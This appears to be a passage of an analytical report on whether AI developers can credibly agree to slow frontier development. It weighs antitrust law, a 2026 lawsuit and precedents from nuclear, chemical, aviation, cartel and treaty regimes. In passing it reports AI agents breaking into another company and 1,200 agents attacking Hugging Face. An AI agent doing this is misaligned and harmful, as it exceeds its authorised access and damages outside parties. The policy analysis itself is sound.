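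The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested an arrangement closer to the model, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. The frontier would stop moving until somebody caught up, and no company could use its lead to extend its lead. (Howard doesn't want AI to slow down. He was arguing that a company that claims to want this should accept his rule, and that Anthropic was doing the opposite.)

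The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious. He thinks companies capture their regulators slowly and mostly in private, whereas AI regulation has become a prominent public issue, and business usually has less influence on those. The journalist Reed Albergotti sees a simpler commercial motive, since each new model costs far more than the last and a slower race would save the laboratories money. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a slowdown was meant to save lives or money, which is also why competition lawyers are worried.

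### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds automatically, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output. If the court decided that restricting output was the agreement's whole purpose, they say, safety arguments would probably not make it legal.

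The nearest precedent is unfavourable to AI developers. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A company can still decide how fast to develop its own AI, or join others in safety research while choosing its own timetable. A 1984 law on joint research protects this kind of cooperation, but only partially, according to Holland & Knight.

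On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

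*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and that they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

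The plaintiffs date the coordination to July, when, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, "the leading AI labs signed a statement". Employees signed that statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to act, so it is weaker evidence of a deal between companies than a statement signed by the companies themselves would be.

The harm may also be hard to prove. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a judge in a separate case dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements with other companies had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers who complain of a slowdown would similarly need to show what they would have received without it. A publicly announced delay to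 a training run might help them, although Anthropic maintains that it decided on its own to delay its run.

The risk of being sued makes holding back less attractive in the stag hunt. Suppose two companies that hold back together expect legal costs worth 0.5, so that each gets 3.5 instead of 4. Each company then has to be 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, up from 67 per cent. If the expected cost is 1, holding back is never better than racing. A company that holds back independently avoids this cost, but has no agreement to assure it that its rival will do the same. The public announcements that helped people coordinate in laboratory games are also the plaintiffs' main evidence.

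The administration has offered little help. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". When AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026). He suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would keep smaller competitors out. Some lawmakers share this worry (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, thinks existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and invited any laboratory with a concern to discuss it.

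At the end of September the White House offered AI companies a voluntary accord. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, signed it, as did the president of OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord does not limit how fast a company develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

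In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether cooperation to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan, but neither guidance nor a review would stop private plaintiffs from suing. Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026) reported on 16 November that a federal judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the consumers' case, which appears to be moving forward. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

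### Which theories fit the record

Much of the record fits the theory of who gains from disclosure. Developers have shared news of attackers and copiers, who threaten them all, but have been more guarded about their own progress. Their promises of restraint have been conditional, which a stag hunt would explain. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promises, knowing that the condition would never be met. Aumann's objection that a promise is uninformative if a player would make it whatever it planned to do also applies to promises made in essays.

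Steps that weaken a company's competitive position are better evidence of its intentions, and there have been a few. In October, Amodei said that holding back the Claude Mythos model from February to June had probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. If he is right, the decision is hard to explain as a move in a simple prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic had other reasons to be careful with a model that could help hackers, such as avoiding blame for an attack. The later delay to pretraining also helped Anthropic protect its weights from theft, which it would want to do even if it expected no agreement.

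The spread of embedded evaluators seems to support the theory that a credible commitment by one company makes others more careful. Anthropic committed first, OpenAI followed within hours, and both had evaluators in place by November. Amodei describes a similar effect in recruitment, where companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when candidates tell them it is why they chose Anthropic instead. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to invite outsiders in, since its agents had broken into another company two months earlier. Nobody can tell how much difference Anthropic's example made, because there is no way to observe what would have happened without it.

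Between February and November, Anthropic dropped a unilateral promise to pause and then unilaterally delayed a training run. It is hard to identify the cause of this change because so much else happened in that time. AI began to speed up AI research, the July incident happened, more than 1,000 employees signed a petition, a researcher resigned in protest and Anthropic sold shares to the public. The change could reflect a rise in the perceived danger, pressure from staff or a wish to reassure investors. The companies also chose which agreements to sign, so those that signed may have been the ones that expected compliance to be easy.

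A clean record is less reassuring when breaches can be kept secret. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer is secretly breaking an agreement, and that outsiders would have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a breach each quarter. After a year without a discovery, the chance that the developer is cheating falls only to 15 per cent. If the chance of discovery were 50 per cent per quarter, it would fall to under 3 per cent, so better access for evaluators would also make a clean record more informative.

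Anthropic has said that it will postpone pretraining again in January if it is not satisfied with its safeguards. If it does so while OpenAI or Google trains a larger model, and METR confirms that the run has not started, the delay would be stronger evidence than any essay could offer that a developer will delay training even when this puts it at a disadvantage.

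## Safety and restraint agreements in other industries

AI developers have only a few years' record of keeping or breaking promises to one another, and much of what they have done is secret. Other industries have been making such agreements for decades. Researchers have compared chemical companies that signed a safety code with companies that didn't, and have studied the internal dealings of cartels whose members had agreed to limit competition.

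### Reactor owners who insure one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect each plant and gives it a confidential rating. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at closed meetings. INPO has no legal authority over its members (GAO, *Nuclear Regulation*, 1991), but utilities have other reasons to do what it asks.

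One is money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the reactor owner's insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The other is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine a plant or close it. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

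A year after the accident, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time. By 2010 they had run more than 90 per cent of the time for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. The country has had no comparable accident since 1979, and Rees treats INPO as a success for self-regulation in *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of the organization. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American utility with a reactor is a member, which leaves no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO's inspections didn't prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

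Equilibrium theory would predict that these utilities would take care, but shared liability alone would not be enough. Suppose an accident costs 60, and a precaution that costs a company 2 makes an accident at its plant 10 percentage points less likely. A company that pays for its own accidents saves 6 on average, so it takes the precaution. If six companies split the bill equally, it saves only 1 and doesn't bother. But the other five would save 5 between them if it did, so they have a reason to pay for an inspector and to punish a company that skips the precaution. Sharing the bill for AI accidents without inspections could therefore make developers less careful. (Reactor owners keep more of the incentive than this example suggests, because an accident also destroys their own plant.)

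Reactor owners also had two advantages that AI developers lack. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so a utility lost little by helping another run its plant better. Much of what INPO asked for was also profitable, because a plant with fewer breakdowns sells more electricity. Pacing, by contrast, would require a developer to give up progress that its rivals might make instead.

Several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. INPO has a committee to hear what new companies need (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong (E&E News, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). If utilities listen to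 INPO partly because they fear the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken that culture.

### A safety code without penalties

The American chemical industry also acted after an accident. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

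Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it didn't require any particular result. For example, a company had to commit to "ongoing reduction" of waste, but it chose how much to reduce and could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but as of 2000 it had never done so.

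In theory, companies would join such a programme and then do little. Suppose the reputation gained from membership is worth 3 to a company whether or not it cleans up. Cleaning up costs it 1 and brings it 0.5 by improving the industry's image. A member then gets 2.5 if it cleans up and 3 if it doesn't. If the association had a 30 per cent chance of catching and expelling a member that did nothing, that member would get only 2.1 on average, and cleaning up would be the better choice.

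King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution, using US government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large companies and well-known ones. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

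Some of that gap may come from differences between plants that the data didn't capture. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although they still found no sign that membership helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a trade association that looked only at its own members could have reported a great success. King and Lenox also suggest the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to companies that hadn't joined.

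The association later made the programme stricter. According to Quality Digest, it offered voluntary peer review in the 1990s, which more than 60 per cent of members used, and adopted a certification system in 2002. Certification by an outside auditor became mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared members' plants with other plants before and after that change, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. But auditors mainly certify that a company has the right management system, and a plant can have one without becoming any safer.

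King later concluded that effective programmes rely on both impartial checks and outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Certification provided impartial checks but did not necessarily add outside pressure.

The promises AI developers made in 2023 and 2024 resemble Responsible Care more than INPO. In both cases, companies set their own targets, reported on themselves and risked little by falling short. But the chemical industry was easier to study because the law required non-members to publish their emissions too. Repeating King and Lenox's test for AI would require comparable data from developers outside the agreement.

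### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

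According to Hooey's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021), the crash led to the reporting system of that name. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and other aviation workers have been able to send NASA confidential reports of dangerous incidents, including their own mistakes. NASA removes the names, analyses the reports and warns the industry about hazards. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the incident another way, it waives the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or people the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

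Without the waiver, a selfish pilot would keep quiet. Suppose the FAA has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a mistake, and the penalty is 10. The expected penalty is then 1 for a pilot who keeps quiet and 10 for one who confesses. With the waiver, a pilot who reports the mistake avoids the expected penalty of 1 and gives up only the time it takes to fill in the form, so even a selfish pilot is better off reporting.

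The calculation works only if pilots believe the promise, and they are less likely to believe it from an agency that punishes mistakes. According to Martin, several reporting systems failed in the decades after the Second World War before the FAA turned to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, describes a "significant bureaucratic battle" over how strong the immunity should be. The rules also named NASA as the recipient of the reports, so the FAA couldn't quietly choose a more compliant one.

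Companies have similar incentives. An airline can usually avoid a fine if it discloses a violation before the FAA learns of it and then fixes the cause. Many airlines also take part in programmes where the airline, the FAA and usually a union review employees' reports together. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists 767 of these programmes at 262 operators. Since 2007, airlines have also pooled flight data through the non-profit MITRE, which lets each airline compare itself with the industry without seeing any one rival's figures.

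By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 alerts, about one alert for every 234 reports. These counts suggest that people are willing to report, but they don't measure how many crashes the reports prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also got better engines, collision warnings and training.

AI developers could copy the waiver and the neutral host fairly easily, but anonymity would be harder. An anonymous flight report is hard to trace because thousands of flights are alike. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and any reader of an anonymous report about 1,200 agents attacking Hugging Face would know whose agents they were. The waiver would also have to exclude deliberate breaches, as it does in aviation. Otherwise a developer could knowingly exceed an agreed limit and then report itself to avoid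 the penalty.

### Rivals who agreed to hold back

Cartels are a closer parallel to agreements on pacing AI development than pilots' reporting of mistakes is. Each cartel member would gain by doing more of what all have promised to limit, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake doesn't help a competitor win. Cartel members limit sales to raise prices at their customers' expense, and decades of prosecutions and research have made cartels the best-documented agreements of restraint between rivals.

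In a simple model of a cartel with six equal members, each gets a sixth of the profit. A member that cheats by charging slightly less can take the whole market until the others respond, and after that nobody makes a profit. The cartel holds if each member values the next period's profit at least five-sixths as much as the present period's, where a period is the time the others need to respond. If companies value next year's profit at 80 per cent of this year's, the others must detect cheating and respond within about ten months. Green and Porter's model, described earlier, also predicts occasional price wars.

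*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reports that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and some last for decades. In the case studies it reviews, cheating ended fewer than a tenth of the cartels. New competitors ended just over a third, and failure to agree on terms ended about a quarter. In larger surveys, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns, but that category includes failed negotiations as well as secret breaches.

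Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel increased their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the members abandoned the cartel the following year. It could have failed even if they had monitored each other perfectly. A pacing agreement would be just as exposed to a developer that hadn't signed.

Cartel members that catch each other cheating seldom start a price war. American sugar refiners ran the Sugar Institute from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. Genesove and Mullin report in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that it never fixed prices or quotas but enforced a code that made secret price cuts easier to detect. The refiners met weekly to adjust the rules and settle what the original agreement had left unclear, and a refiner accused of cheating could defend itself before the Institute.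 The Institute kept writing rules against the new ways of cheating that refiners found. When refiners caught a violation, they usually ignored it or matched it.

This is much milder than a grim trigger and closer to the leniency of the students in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment. It also differs from Green and Porter's model, because the refiners could investigate and discuss a suspicious event before responding.

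*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that authorities in the United States or Europe had convicted since 1990. About 80 per cent exchanged figures to check on one another, and a third had a compensation scheme for members whose sales differed from their quota. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a company selling more than its quota had to slow down, and if it was still well over at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such a scheme were significantly less likely to break up, while the 19 per cent that had carried out punishments were more likely to break up.

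That doesn't prove that punishment destroys cartels, since members who already distrust each other have more to punish. Convicted cartels may also be atypical, because authorities may never notice those that collapse quickly. But the compensation schemes are consistent with the theory on false alarms. A company can miss its quota because demand changed, and a scheme agreed in advance corrects the difference without anyone having to prove cheating.

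AI developers could agree to a similar rule, requiring a developer that used more computing power than agreed in one quarter to use less in the next. The rule would work less well for them than for vitamin makers, because a company that has sold too many vitamins can buy some back, but a developer can't give back what it learned from a training run.

Cartels were also more likely to fail when a member was close to bankruptcy, while changes in market interest rates did not affect stable ones. A developer that needs to impress investors within months may therefore be a poor partner, however patient the rest of the industry is. Cartels also seem to learn from experience. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade without much success, formed a better-policed cartel in 1894, and in 1906 formed one that lasted 50 years. If the danger from AI grows within a few years, developers won't have time for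 that many attempts.

Antitrust authorities also reward the first cartel member to confess, often with complete immunity from fines. A safety agreement could do the same for a company that reported a joint breach. But companies choose which agreements to report. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc told the authorities about a cartel that had stopped raising prices, but kept quiet about another that was still profitable. Developers that were all gaining from a secret breach might keep quiet too.

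The practices that sustain cartels would also look suspicious in a safety agreement. Several European cartels sent their sales figures to Fides, a Swiss company that combined them and returned the totals. An evaluator that collected figures on computing power from rival developers would be doing something similar, so it would need a clear legal basis before starting.

### What high compliance shows

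Treaties seldom carry formal penalties, yet governments break them less often than one might expect. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that few breaches are deliberate. They recommend clearer rules, help for governments that fall behind, and aiming for an acceptable overall level of compliance instead of a perfect one. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) largely accept this record of compliance but reply that most treaties require little of governments.

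Suppose two companies each decide how many weeks to test a model before release. Each week of testing by either company adds 0.8 to both companies' payoffs, and testing for *w* weeks subtracts 0.04*w*² from the tester's own payoff. Without an agreement, each tests for ten weeks. The table shows what happens if they promise to test for longer, assuming that a company that cheats goes back to ten weeks and its rival later responds by doing the same permanently.

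| Weeks promised | Gain to each from the agreement | Extra gain from cheating for one period | Value of the next period needed to prevent cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Both companies would fully comply with the ten-week agreement, but it would achieve nothing. A 20-week agreement is best for the two companies together, but cheating on it is four times as tempting as cheating on a 15-week one. Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it moves the parties from what they would have done without it, and they argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. If they are right, we can learn little from compliance with shallow agreements about whether the parties would keep a deep one.

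Yet costly rules sometimes get better compliance than cheap ones. In 1994 the political scientist Ronald Mitchell described two ways governments had tried to stop oil tankers from dumping oily water at sea. Limits on how much a ship could discharge had little effect, because hardly anyone could see a breach in mid-ocean. A later rule required expensive equipment, such as separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and an owner without them would have struggled to get the certificates and insurance needed to trade. The equipment rule cost owners more but was much easier to enforce. The case therefore supports Downs and colleagues on the need for enforcement, but it also shows that enforcement need not mean punishing breaches afterwards.

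Chayes and Chayes may still be right about many individual breaches. The sugar refiners needed weekly meetings because their rules were unclear, and a developer could miss a testing deadline because it had too few testers. Clearer wording and help would solve those problems but wouldn't deter a company that understood the rule, could follow it and expected to gain by breaking it.

### Four features compared

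The table compares these cases with a possible pacing agreement between AI developers. "Prize" means what a party could gain by breaking the agreement while others kept it.

| | Shared liability for one party's accident | Outside enforcer | Repeated, observable conduct | Prize for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, by law | The NRC, helped by insurers | Regular inspections | Small |
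| Chemicals before certification | Reputation only | None for the code itself | Emissions, but not compliance with the code | Savings on clean-up |
| Aviation reporting | Mostly reputation | The FAA | Many flights and reports, though silence is hard to see | Small |
| Cartels | None | None, and the authorities try to break them up | Prices and sales, after some effort | Large but usually temporary |
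| Treaties | Rare | Rare | Depends on the rule | From almost nothing to a military advantage |
| AI pacing | Little by law, though a disaster could harm everyone | None yet | Releases, but internal models only through evaluators | Possibly very large and permanent |

Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most. INPO had more favourable conditions than Responsible Care on nearly every count, so any of them could explain its better results. Many cartels, however, last for years even though they can't enforce their agreements in court, so rivals can evidently restrain one another without an outside enforcer if they can see what the others are doing and cheating brings only a brief advantage.

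Embedded evaluators could give AI developers the first of those conditions, but the second is harder to arrange. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each company gets 4 per period when both hold back, a company that values the next period at 90 per cent of this one expects 40 from permanent cooperation and 23 from cheating. If cheating also has a 10 per cent chance of producing a lead that nobody can overcome, the company will cheat if it values that lead at more than about 193, nearly five times as much as permanent cooperation. If the chance is 30 per cent, a lead worth twice as much as cooperation is enough. Reactor owners, airlines and vitamin makers had no realistic hope of such a lead, so their records can't show whether a developer with that hope would keep its promise.
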